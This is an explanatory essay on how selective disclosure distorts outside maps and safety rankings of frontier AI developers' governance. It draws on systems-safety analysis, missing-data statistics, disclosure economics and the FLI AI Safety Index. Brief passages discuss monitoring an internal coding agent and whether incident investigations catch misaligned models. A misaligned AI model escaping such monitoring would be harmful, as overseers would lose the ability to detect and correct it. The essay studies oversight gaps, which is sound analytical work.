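# How Opacity Biases Public Maps of Frontier AI Lab Governance

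## What a public map of lab governance shows, and how facts reach it

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many times a year, each has to decide which dangers to test a new model for, whether the results are good enough, who may use the model and when to withdraw it. A company's governance is the set of rules and offices through which it makes these decisions, and most of that work happens in meetings and messages that outsiders don't see. Regulators, investors, journalists and researchers piece it together from published policies, legal filings, press reports and occasional leaks. They produce a public map, an account of who in an AI company can make, check or stop which safety decisions. Such a map can mislead even if every detail is correct, because the facts that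 reach the public are not a representative sample of what happens.

### A company with four boxes

A hypothetical developer has a board, a chief executive, a safety committee and a deployment team. Before the deployment team puts a model into use, it tests the model and sends the results to the safety committee, which can clear the release or hold it. The committee reports to the chief executive, who can overrule it. The chief executive briefs the board, which can order a halt or dismiss the chief executive. On a diagram, downward arrows mark the powers, or control actions, which are the decisions or orders by which one party constrains another. Upward arrows mark the reports, or feedback, from which the party in control learns what is happening below it.

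Diagrams like this come from systems-safety engineering, the study of how to keep aircraft, reactors and other complex systems from doing harm. Older methods explained an accident as a chain of broken parts and human errors. In 2004 the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, proposed treating accidents as failures of control and including management in the analysis. Her example is the space shuttle Challenger, in which a rubber seal let hot gas escape. Data from earlier flights had already shown the seals eroding, and engineers had worried about cold weather, but the launch decision process did not deal adequately with either. Safety researchers have since applied the approach to AI companies. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, argued that the diagram should include a developer's internal roles and processes.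 Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used public documents to draw such a diagram for a generic developer.

Even the four-box company has a weakness that a list of job titles would not show. Its board holds the strongest power, but everything it knows about a release comes from the chief executive, whose decision it may need to reverse. In the *STPA Handbook*, a manual for this kind of hazard analysis, Leveson and her co-author John Thomas list several flaws that drawing the diagram can expose. A controller may lack the feedback it needs to choose a safe action, feedback may go to someone with no power to act on it, or two controllers may be able to give the same party conflicting orders. Leveson and Thomas also warn that a control structure doesn't imply that orders are obeyed, which matters a good deal for public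 maps. An arrow means that a channel for orders or reports exists, but whether anyone has used it, or listened, needs separate evidence.

OpenAI's published rules have nearly the same structure. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do at set thresholds. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, so a map that relies on the April 2025 version needs a date.

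### Who decides what appears

Most public maps of lab governance draw on eight kinds of evidence. Someone has to release each kind, and it is not always the same party.

| Evidence | What it can show | Who decides whether it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Standing rules: who recommends, who approves, at what thresholds | The developer, above any minimum that the law sets |
| System card (the document a developer publishes with a model) | Tests, risks and safeguards for that model | The developer, above any minimum that the law sets |
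| Filing | Corporate structure, risks and incidents, as a statute defines them | Lawmakers create the duty, the developer writes the text, and the agency may keep it private |
| Company survey | Answers to questions that an outsider chose | The developer, by replying or declining |
| Journalism | Disputes, departures, reorganisations | Sources willing to talk, then editors |
| Leak | Internal documents and messages | An insider, who may be risking a job or a lawsuit |
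| Court exhibit or testimony | Whatever a litigant demanded and a judge admitted | Litigants and judges |
| Outside assessment | What an assessor found with the access available | The developer grants access, and a contract may limit publication |

The developer is involved in five of the eight. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers deliberately disclose most of the information that circulates about their practices, whether by choice, by industry custom or because a law requires it. The AI Safety Index, a set of grades from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, also depends in part on which survey questions companies choose to answer.

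The law requires AI companies to disclose some facts about their governance but lets them decide what to disclose about the rest. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices align with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and with California's SB 53, which obliges frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In it, the company says that its older Preparedness Framework will continue to cover practices that exceed the legal requirements.

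All of this is evidence of rules, and Leveson's discussion of the Three Mile Island reactor accident illustrates the limits of such evidence. The operators sent a command to a valve and saw a signal that it had moved, but the signal showed only that power had reached the valve. Similarly, a published framework shows that a company issued a rule, but not what its staff did next.

To learn how a company actually behaves, analysts mostly need sources it doesn't control, and those are incomplete. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, as Constantin (2026) recounted in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Anyone mapping the company's governance has to choose between a newspaper's report and an interested party's denial. Confidentiality agreements keep many witnesses in the field quiet, and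 those who do talk often stay anonymous. Bommasani and colleagues noted that companies' terms of service often prohibit independent safety research, and that readers of an outside assessment need to know whether the developer paid for it and what the assessor was free to disclose.

Court cases sometimes reveal facts about governance that policy documents leave out. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company, says the board's Safety and Security Committee governs safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. Evidence that the committee had used this authority came from *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's suit over OpenAI's nonprofit commitments. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the case that the committee had delayed model releases. A map based only on policy documents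 would have included the committee's authority but not the fact that it had been used.

### Four conditions for a place on the map

A fact about a company's governance appears on a public map only if four conditions are met. First, it must be true (a committee did hold back a release, for example). Second, someone inside the company must have recorded it in minutes or a ticket, or remembered it well enough to testify. Third, someone must have made it public, as Musk's lawsuit did for the delays at OpenAI. Fourth, the analyst must have found it. If any condition fails, the map has a blank, and the blank looks the same whichever condition failed.

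Write *r* for the chance that someone inside recorded a fact that exists, *p* for the chance that a recorded fact became public, and *a* for the chance that the analyst found a public one. The chance *s* that an existing fact appears on the map is then

*s* = *r* × *p* × *a*

Each chance is conditional on the step before it, so the product is exact even if the steps are not independent. For faults, *r* rises with detection effort, meaning how hard a developer looks for its own faults. The chance *p* depends mainly on the developer's disclosure rate, the share of what it knows on a given matter that it makes public, though leaks and lawsuits add a little. The analyst controls only *a*.

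Suppose, with invented numbers, that the safety committees of two developers each held 50 releases. At the first developer, *r* is 0.9, *p* is 0.5 and *a* is 0.8, which gives an *s* of 0.36 and about 18 holds on the map. At the second, the figures are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.8, which give an *s* of just under 0.1 and about 5 holds. This uneven opacity would lead a reader to conclude, wrongly, that the first committee was nearly four times as active, or that the first company's models were nearly four times as troubled. If opacity had been uniform, with an *s* of 0.1 at both companies, the map would have contained 5 holds for each, which is far too few but would have kept the comparison accurate.

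This bias can also arise within a single company. Suppose a developer made 400 release decisions, of which 360 were approvals and 40 were holds. Half of the holds reach the public record because they cause arguments, while only one in twenty approvals does because approvals attract little interest. The record then contains 20 holds and 18 approvals, so holds make up 53% of the record but only 10% of the decisions. A map is biased in this way whenever *s* differs between the developers, or the kinds of decision, being compared. Differences in *r*, *p* and *a* could in principle cancel out, but an analyst would need a reason to think they do.

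### Why more reading cures only some gaps

Statisticians classify missing data by why it is missing. *Investigating the missing data mechanism in quality of life outcomes*, a study of patient questionnaires, gives two examples. A form may be lost in the post, which has nothing to do with how the patient felt. Or the patient may have been too ill to fill it in, so the gap depends on the answer the form would have contained. Data of the second kind is called *missing not at random*. Leaving out the lost forms doesn't systematically bias the results, but leaving out the sickest patients makes the group look healthier than it is.

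Some gaps in a governance map are unrelated to what the missing document says, such as a dead link to an old system card or a court filing that the analyst happened to overlook. But when a company shelves a risk review because its conclusions were bad, the document's content causes the gap. Other industries have withheld unfavourable findings on a large scale. Bommasani and colleagues recount how energy companies modelled global warming accurately from the 1960s to the 1980s while stressing uncertainty in public. An intermediate kind of gap depends only on something the analyst can see. If a law makes larger companies publish more, for instance, comparing large companies only with one another removes much of the distortion.

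Reading more raises *a* but doesn't change *r* or *p*. In the company with 400 decisions, an analyst who reads a random half of the public record will find about 10 holds and 9 approvals, or 53% holds. A colleague who reads all of it will find 20 and 18, again 53%. The extra reading makes the wrong figure seem more reliable without bringing it closer to the true 10%. If holds and approvals had become public at the same rate, the first analyst's figure might still have been off by chance, but further reading would have tended to correct it.

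Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, put the point in general form. The error in an average that someone takes from a partial record equals

ρ × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × σ

where *f* is the fraction of all cases that are in the record, σ is the standard deviation (how much the cases vary), and ρ is the correlation between a case's value and its presence in the record. When the chance of recording a case has nothing to do with its value, ρ is zero on average. In the example, count a hold as 1 and an approval as 0. Then *f* is 0.095, σ is 0.3 and ρ is about 0.46, and the product is 0.43, the distance between 53% and 10%. The formula does allow the error to shrink as *f* grows. But no amount of reading can push *f* past 0.095 when the other 362 decisions are not public.

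A much smaller correlation can still do harm. From a survey on the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. At that level, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, are as accurate as a random sample of about 400. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two vaccination surveys in India and found that the larger one was less accurate. The survey with a median of 25,000 respondents overstated uptake by 37% on average, and the one with 2,700 by 14%.

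Meng's formula is harder to apply to governance maps than to surveys for two reasons. It assumes the recorded values are true, but a company's description of its own decisions may be flattering or vague. An analyst also can't calculate ρ for a real developer, because that would require the unpublished decisions. Even whether ρ is positive or negative has to be argued, since a company may withhold reviews that went badly while reporters look for exactly those reviews. Evidence from a different kind of source can help where more evidence from the same source can't, as the testimony about OpenAI's delayed releases did, although evidence from lawsuits has its own bias because it centers on disputes.

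Unequal values of *s* distort maps of AI companies in three main ways. A developer that discloses more can look both better governed and more prone to faults than one that discloses little. Unlike crises, routine decisions, which a company makes through ordinary procedure and without public dispute, mostly leave no public trace. Decisions about internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, hardly appear.

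## Deciding what a developer's silence means

If an analyst finds no mention of a power to halt deployments, the power may not exist, may exist but be unpublished, or may be described in a document the analyst missed. Silence means there is no public statement on whether a control or event exists. Before drawing conclusions from silence, the analyst needs to record how thoroughly anyone has searched for such a statement.

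### Five entries instead of a blank

Mapmakers can distinguish these cases by giving every control on the map (any power, check or report it could show) one of five entries.

| Entry | When it applies | What the map shows |
|---|---|---|
| Stated present | The developer describes the control specifically enough for someone to check | An arrow, with the source and its date |
| Stated absent | The developer says that it lacks the control | A confirmed gap |
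| Contradicted by evidence | Another source conflicts with what the developer says | The arrow, with the conflicting evidence beside it |
| Searched for and not found | The analyst looked in listed places on a given date and found no statement | A dotted arrow, with a record of the search |
| Not searched for | Nobody has looked yet | A mark for unfinished work |

Companies have little reason to volunteer that they lack something, but they sometimes do. Carlucci and colleagues quote a risk report of April 2026 in which Anthropic says it did not evaluate how well its follow-up investigations of incidents catch the behaviour of misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developer did not intend. This stated absence tells a reader more than the same gap would at a company that had never raised the subject.

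The dispute over whether OpenAI still has a preparedness team belongs under "contradicted by evidence". If an analyst chooses one account and deletes the other, later readers can't reassess the question. The category also covers the reverse case, in which a company denies having a practice but a court exhibit shows the company using it.

The last two entries are the easiest to confuse, because both leave the map without a statement. "Not searched for" means only that the analyst hasn't looked. "Searched for and not found" is a finding about the public record, and the analyst should note which documents they read and which words they searched for, since one company's "pause" may be another's "suspension" or "rollback".

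Suppose a map covers 20 controls. According to public sources, nine are present and one is absent, and the sources conflict on another. The mapmakers searched for five more and didn't find them, and they didn't search for the remaining four. This evidence shows one gap and one dispute. It doesn't yet settle whether the company has the nine controls that were not found or not searched for. But a reader who sees nine arrows and eleven blanks will conclude that the company lacks more than half of the controls, and an index that scores undisclosed items as zero builds the same conclusion into its grades.

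### Absences in the published frameworks

Carlucci and colleagues followed a similar rule when they modeled their generic developer, a composite company that uses an AI coding agent internally. Their method, *Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis*, comes from a 2015 MIT thesis by C. H. Fleming. It starts from a document that sets out who is meant to control what in a system, which orders they may give, and how they learn the results. AI companies don't publish such a document, so the researchers compiled one.

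In their first pass, the researchers used only developers' published safety frameworks, system cards and risk reports, along with enacted law. They labelled each element of the control structure as explicit, implicit or absent in these sources. An element was implicit if something else in the sources required it. For example, an order presupposes some way of finding out whether it worked. If the structure needed an element that the sources did not supply, the researchers recorded it as absent and did not try to fill the gap.

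The resulting model has 21 rows, each listing a controller, an action, the thing acted upon and a feedback channel. It produced about 50 findings on whether the published structure was complete and consistent. The record covered monitoring and enforcement in fair detail, including the typical delay of about 30 minutes between an agent finishing a task and a person reviewing a flagged case. It had much less detail on who sets policy and who coordinates.

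Four control actions had no named executor:

- maintaining the policy on which sensitive internal resources a model may use
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing the quarterly summaries that California's SB 53 requires
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of a model when confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

The researchers give the second of these more weight than the others because it corresponds to legal duties that outsiders would expect to be able to verify. They also found four enforcement mechanisms, including the list of commands that an agent may run without approval, for which the sources describe how the policy is enforced but not who writes it. In five of the 21 rows, the feedback channel is missing. Two of those rows are decisions by the executive-level safety officer, so the public record shows who can authorise a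 deployment but not what information reaches that person.

The researchers also found that the published material names a safety officer who can expand deployment, by letting a model into temporary internal use before a full audit, but nobody who can contract it. One row of their table, however, gives the same officer a general power to authorise or restrict the scope of deployment. The clear gap is therefore narrower, in that the material names nobody with the specific power to pull back a model already in use.

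Carlucci and colleagues warn against reading these absences as proof that nobody does the job, since the company may have an internal owner it has not disclosed. In the five-entry scheme, all of them go under "searched for and not found". An implied element belongs there too, with a note, because the analyst inferred it and the company did not state it.

The researchers made one exception to their rule. They treated a practice as present without a source if the whole industry assumes it so widely that silence would not reasonably suggest absence. For example, a company that never mentions passwords presumably uses them. The exception covers only whether the practice exists, not who configures or audits it. It is sensible but easy to abuse, because analysts are tempted to write "every serious company does this" about any control that seems important, so a map should mark such entries as assumptions.

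The second pass used different evidence: operational research, investigative reporting, whistleblower accounts and trackers of whether companies keep their commitments. The researchers used it to judge each requirement from the first pass as evidenced, violated or unknown. These verdicts did not change the model of the published structure, so companies' statements and the other evidence stayed in separate columns. A "violated" verdict corresponds to "contradicted by evidence" on the map. The researchers turned each "unknown" into a specific request for disclosure.

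The researchers had worried that public information would be too thin for their methods, but they found enough to construct a plausible control structure and identify hazards in it. Public documents could not show how people actually do the work, for instance whether review becomes more lenient as the volume of code grows. Answering that requires operational data over time, which only the developers have.

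An analyst mapping a named company can use this procedure but not its results. The composite pools sources from several developers, so an element that counts as present may appear in only one company's risk report. The researchers also say that other analysts using the same sources would plausibly draw a different structure. The figure of 50 partly reflects how finely the researchers divided their own structure.

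### The case for treating silence as bad news

The entries so far only describe the record, but economists have a well-known argument for going further and treating silence as a sign that the company has something to hide. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates it with a seller of boxed apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, the seller knows how many are inside, and buyers know that the seller knows. If the seller says nothing, buyers can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have gained by promising at least three. By the same logic, they can conclude that a seller who promises at least six has exactly six.

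The same reasoning applies to halt powers. Suppose that readers would credit a developer with 10 points for a strong halt power, 5 for a limited one and 0 for none, and that the three kinds of developer are equally common. If every developer stayed silent, readers would credit each with the average, 5. Developers with a strong power would gain by publishing it, because readers would then credit them with 10. The average among the silent would fall to 2.5, so developers with a limited power would publish too. Only developers with no power would stay silent, and readers would infer from their silence that they had none. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

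In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer's best response is what Milgrom called "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response to that is to reveal everything.

The argument depends on several premises, and governance disclosures meet some of them better than others.

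*The developer knows the fact, and readers know that it knows.* This assumption holds for a standing power, since a company almost certainly knows whether its rules let a committee stop a release. It is much less safe for questions of quality, such as how often reviewers miss a serious fault.

*Statements are true, and someone can verify them.* Grossman contrasted the weight of a diamond, which is easy to check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. He reasoned that when checking is free, buyers will treat a claim the seller refuses to guarantee as silence. By the same reasoning, a coder may count "A majority of the committee can stop a release" as stated present, but should count "we maintain robust oversight" as silence about any particular control.

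*Disclosure costs nothing.* Grossman limited this part of his analysis to facts that are cheap both to communicate and to verify.

*Everyone agrees on what is good news.* The model assumes that all buyers prefer more apples. But a strong halt power might reassure a regulator and worry a customer who needs uninterrupted service, so a developer could keep quiet about it to avoid alarming the customer.

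*Readers can tell that something is missing.* Milgrom stated that the buyer in his model can in effect verify the claim "I have reported everything I know". He suggested modelling a buyer who can't check how many facts the salesman knows, but did not pursue it. Outsiders are in that position with AI companies, because a reader who has never heard of a certain kind of internal review won't notice when a company doesn't mention it.

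Treating silence as bad news assumes that readers can take in everything a developer discloses. Milgrom examined a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The salesman then reports the most favourable items, and the buyer infers only that the rest are no better than the least favourable item reported. Someone skimming a system card of several hundred pages is in a similar position.

*Readers draw the harsh conclusion.* Without this, a developer with nothing to show can stay quiet at no cost.

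### Costs, ignorance and trusting readers

Later work relaxed these premises. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) credits papers by Jovanovic in 1982 and Verrecchia in 1983 with showing that if disclosure is costly, only those above some threshold will disclose. In the points example, suppose that a developer loses 3 points by publishing. The developer with the strong power still gains by publishing, since it ends up with 7. The developer with the limited power would end up with 2, less than the 2.5 that readers give to silence, so it stays quiet. Readers can then no longer distinguish it from the developer with no power.

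Carlucci and colleagues point out that figures on monitoring coverage or on exceptions to security rules could help an attacker. They recommend publishing summaries and giving the full data to an auditor under confidentiality. A company's silence about such details is therefore weak evidence that the details are bad. Security is a weaker excuse for silence about which committee can stop a release, because it is harder to see what an attacker would gain from knowing that.

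A company may also be silent because it doesn't have the information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold facts, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. Later economists took the paper's answer to be that outsiders can't tell a manager who is hiding a forecast from one who has none. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) states in Bayesian terms that, for a given standard of what is worth disclosing, silence is stronger evidence of concealment when the sender is more likely to have the information.

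Suppose that a company's code review is equally likely to be good or poor, and that a company publishes a measurement only if it made one and the result was good. If 90% of companies measure, a silent company has a 91% chance of having a poor review. If 30% measure, the chance is 59%, not far above the initial 50%. Unravelling is therefore a better guide to silence about formal powers than to silence about how well those powers work.

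Readers are also too trusting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory in a laboratory game in which a sender chose whether to disclose private information and a receiver then had to act. The experimenters also recorded what each player believed, which let them separate mistaken beliefs about the other player from poor responses to those beliefs. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts, but unravelling was incomplete. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of what they had not been told. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average.

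The receivers were too trusting when they didn't get repeated feedback. Readers of governance documents rarely get any feedback, since only an occasional lawsuit or leak reveals what a developer withheld. This is a reason to expect the laboratory result to apply to them too, though a regulator with a legal staff may interpret silence differently from a student in an experiment.

Trusting readers can also make companies disclose less. In the stock-market model of *The Dog that Did Not Bark*, investors who overlook what a missing announcement implies treat it as better news than it is, so firms face less pressure to disclose and do so less. For AI companies, the more forgiving the audience, the more likely a company with a good control is to leave it undescribed, and the less an analyst can infer from any single silence.

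### How far silence should move an estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, can combine these considerations. Suppose an analyst starts with a probability of 0.6 that a developer has an independent halt power, one held by somebody outside the chain of people who want the release. Assume that a developer without the power stays silent. Write *d* for the probability that a developer with the power would publish it. If a thorough search finds nothing, the probability that the power exists becomes

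0.6 × (1 − *d*) / [0.6 × (1 − *d*) + 0.4]

Of 100 such developers, 60 would have the power. If *d* is 0.5, 30 of those 60 publish. That leaves 70 silent developers, 30 with the power and 40 without, so the probability that a silent developer has the power falls from 0.6 to 0.43. If *d* is 0.9, only 6 developers with the power are silent alongside the 40 without, and the probability drops to 0.13. If *d* is 0.1, the silent group contains 54 with the power and 40 without, and the probability is 0.57. Depending on *d*, silence can therefore be strong evidence that a developer lacks the power or almost no evidence at all.

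A reader who ignores silence and stays at 0.6 also gives the developer less to gain from publishing the power. Publishing raises that reader's estimate by 0.4, compared with 0.87 for a reader who would have dropped to 0.13 if the developer had stayed silent.

The calculation also shows why the map needs separate entries for failed searches and for searches that nobody made. To include *a*, again the analyst's chance of finding a public statement, the formula uses *d* × *a* in place of *d*. If *d* is 0.9 and the search would have caught only half of such statements, the analyst should lower the estimate from 0.6 to 0.45, not to 0.13. If the analyst did not search, *a* is zero and the estimate stays at 0.6.

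The assumption that developers without the power stay silent can fail, for example when a law or a questionnaire prompts them to answer. If half of each group disclosed its answer, 30 developers with the power and 20 without it would remain silent. The probability that a silent developer has the power would still be 0.6, so silence would not be evidence either way. For embarrassing facts, the effect can reverse. A company whose chief executive has never overruled the safety committee may be happy to say so, while one whose chief executive has done so keeps quiet. Silence then raises the probability that an overruling has occurred.

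### Estimating the usual disclosure rate

A developer's silence is informative only as far as the analyst knows how much the developer usually discloses on such matters. One way to estimate that rate is to list comparable controls that the developer certainly had and count how many it had already published. The proof that each control existed must come from a source other than the developer's own publications, such as testimony, a regulator's records, an outside assessment or a leak. If the analyst compiles the list from the developer's published frameworks, every control on it will already be public, and any developer will appear to disclose 100% of its controls.

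Suppose outside evidence confirms 12 standing powers at a developer, 9 of which were already in its published documents. The estimated disclosure rate is 0.75, and silence about a halt power lowers the probability that it exists from 0.6 to 0.27. But 12 powers is a small sample. A developer with a true rate of 0.5 would disclose nine or more about 7% of the time, and one with a true rate of 0.9 would disclose nine or fewer about 11% of the time. If the analyst can't rule out either rate, the map should show a range from 0.13 to 0.43.

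The choice of which facts to compare matters more than the arithmetic. OpenAI had published its board committee's authority, but the committee's delays of releases came to light in court. A disclosure rate calculated from formal powers would make the company's silence about particular delays seem much stronger evidence that none occurred than it is. Formal powers and their uses need separate rates, as do facts that the law requires a company to disclose and facts that a security team would want to keep private. Because lawsuits centre on disputes, the controls they confirm may be ones that the company was unusually keen or reluctant to publicise beforehand.

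When a developer has too few confirmed items, an analyst can use data from its peers, but the estimate is weaker. Suppose 4 in 10 similar companies publish a halt power. That share equals the proportion that have the power multiplied by the rate at which those companies publish it. If 60% have it, the rate is 0.67, and the probability that a silent company has it falls to 0.33. If 80% have it, the rate is 0.5, and the probability falls only to 0.67. The peer data fit both assumptions equally well, so the result depends on the analyst's initial guess about how many companies have the power.

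Several silences from one company are also not independent evidence. If its lawyers decided to publish nothing about board procedure, its silence on five board powers reflects that one decision. If a leak then reveals that the board has one of those powers, the analyst should lower the estimated disclosure rate for the whole group and raise the probability that the board has each of the other four.

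## Comparing governance grades when some developers disclose more

People who compare developers often want a ranking, which requires scoring every company, even on controls it hasn't disclosed.
Treating nondisclosure as failure gives secretive companies a low rank whether or not their practices are bad, while treating it as average ranks companies that hide bad practices higher than they should be.

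The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is a prominent ranking of this kind. It covers nine developers and 37 indicators in six domains, including governance and accountability. The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent every company a questionnaire, which five of the nine returned. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains. The scale runs from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

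The table shows the results alongside those of the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025).

| Company | Answered survey, 2025 / 2026 | Overall, 2025 | Overall, 2026 | Governance, 2025 / 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes / yes | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | B- / B |
| OpenAI | yes / yes | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | C+ / C |
| Google DeepMind | yes / yes | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | C- / C- |
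| Meta | no / yes | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | D / D+ |
| Z.ai | yes / yes | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | D / F |
| Alibaba Cloud | no / no | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | D+ / D- |
| xAI | yes / no | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | D / F |
| DeepSeek | no / no | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | D / F |
| Mistral | not graded / no | not graded | 0.33 (F) | not graded / F |

(The 2026 edition also calls OpenAI's overall grade a C+ in one place, but 2.28 falls just short of the 2.3 needed.)

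### How disclosure gets into a grade

Some of the indicators measure disclosure itself. Ten of the 37 belong to the information sharing domain, and one of those ten is whether the company answered the institute's survey. If reviewers weighted the ten equally, going from an F to an A on that indicator would add 0.4 to the domain score and about 0.07 to the overall score. The same amount separated xAI in fourth place from Meta in sixth in December 2025.

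Disclosure also gives graders evidence for indicators that measure something other than disclosure. The institute rates each company's whistleblowing policy, the rules that protect employees who report wrongdoing, on 29 items, each scored out of 10. In 2025, Meta's public code of conduct mentioned such a policy, but outsiders couldn't read it, and Meta scored zero on all four items about AI safety. In its 2026 survey response, Meta said the policy covers several kinds of wrongdoing, including breaches of its safety framework and misleading statements to regulators. It then scored 10 on three of the four items, and its average across all 29 rose from 2.2 to 4.7. Meta may have improved the policy in the meantime, and it said it was developing further reporting procedures for AI risks, but some of the rise probably came from disclosing provisions that already existed.

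A company that doesn't publish its policies can receive the same score as a company that has none. The institute gives zero points for whistleblowing where it has no information. Mistral, a French developer, states on its website that it has a formal whistleblower policy, but the institute found no public copy. Mistral scored zero on all but two of the 29 points. DeepSeek, for which the institute found no policy, scored zero on all 29. A reader of the table can't tell which of Mistral's zeros reflect missing protections and which reflect unpublished ones. In the five-entry scheme for maps, most of these zeros would be entered as "searched for and not found".

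These zeros don't directly determine the final grade, because reviewers see the underlying evidence and can discount them. The reviewers seem to have done so unevenly. For the companies with the least evidence, some wrote that there was little to evaluate, while others noted in the companies' favour that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor strategy and implementation, because companies control what they disclose. It also has to assume that official reports are truthful.

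A developer that answers a survey question can give reviewers more to criticise than one that leaves it blank. OpenAI said in its survey response that outside testers had finished their safety tests only after the company had put the model into broad internal use. The institute's recommendations to OpenAI now include assessing such risks before internal use.

### Did the survey move xAI and Meta?

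Between the editions, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, stopped answering the survey and fell from fourth place to seventh, while Meta started answering and rose from sixth to fourth. Answering may have affected their ranks, but these changes are not a controlled test of that.

The other companies' results make that reading doubtful. DeepSeek didn't answer in either year, and its score fell by 0.55, slightly more than xAI's fall of 0.52. In governance, xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai all went from a D to an F, although Z.ai, a Chinese developer, answered both times. In information sharing, xAI and DeepSeek each dropped by one letter. The decline in the lower half of the table between December and July didn't depend on which companies had stopped replying.

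When xAI sent no reply in 2026, the institute reused the company's 2025 answers, and xAI's average in the whistleblowing table stayed at 1.0. The missing reply therefore can't have lowered xAI's governance grade through that table. But six of the 29 individual scores changed, including anonymous reporting, which went from 5 to 0, and confidentiality, which went from 0 to 4, even though the institute lists only the old survey reply as its source for xAI. Some of the movement between editions comes from graders reading the same material differently.

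The case for a survey effect is a little stronger for Meta, the only company whose overall score rose. But besides completing the survey, Meta had by mid-2026 published a more detailed safety framework and a safety report on a new flagship model, Muse Spark, and the institute credited it with more internal and external testing. The published framework alone could explain why Meta's grade for safety frameworks rose from D+ to C-. Reviewers also noticed that Meta's attitude toward advanced AI risks changed after a leadership reshuffle.

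xAI's circumstances had changed as well. SpaceX bought the company in February 2026, and reviewers criticised it over reports that its chatbot Grok had produced sexualised images of minors on a large scale. That scandal can't account for much of the fall directly, because xAI already had an F for current harms, but it may have coloured reviewers' judgement elsewhere.

The assessment also changed. The institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and two of the eight reviewers left while one joined. Ranks also exaggerate the result, because the companies in fourth to eighth place in 2025 scored within 0.19 of one another, so small changes in score could reorder them.

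The survey may still have affected the grades, but nobody can say by how much, because one company started answering it, another stopped, and other things changed at the same time.

### An index of disclosure alone

Comparing safety grades with a ranking that measures only disclosure can show how closely the grades follow it. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they make public, from training data sources to how people use their models. The mean score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14.

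Eight companies appear both there and in the July 2026 safety ranking. From most to least transparent, they are Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and xAI. The safety ranking orders the same eight as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, from −1 for exact opposites to 1 for a perfect match. It is calculated from *d*, the difference between a company's two ranks, and *n*, the number of companies:

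1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The largest differences in rank are DeepSeek's three places and xAI's two. The squared differences add up to 18, so with eight companies the rank correlation is 1 − 108/504, or 0.79.

This apparently strong agreement rests on only eight companies. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.96, and even that assumes the companies are a random sample, which they aren't. The correlation also depends heavily on Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which take the top three places in both lists. Among the other five companies, it is only 0.2. The December 2025 safety ranking, which is closer in date to the transparency scores, gives a correlation of 0.71 for the seven companies in both.

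Even a reliable correlation of 0.79 would have several possible explanations. Disclosure might raise safety grades, well-run companies might disclose more, or large companies with many policy staff might do well at both. The two indices also count different kinds of disclosure. Many of the transparency indicators concern data, computing power and energy use, from which a reader can learn little about who can stop a release. In late 2025, xAI was near the bottom for transparency but had answered the safety survey and ranked fourth for safety. An analyst therefore can't use a company's transparency score as its disclosure rate for governance.

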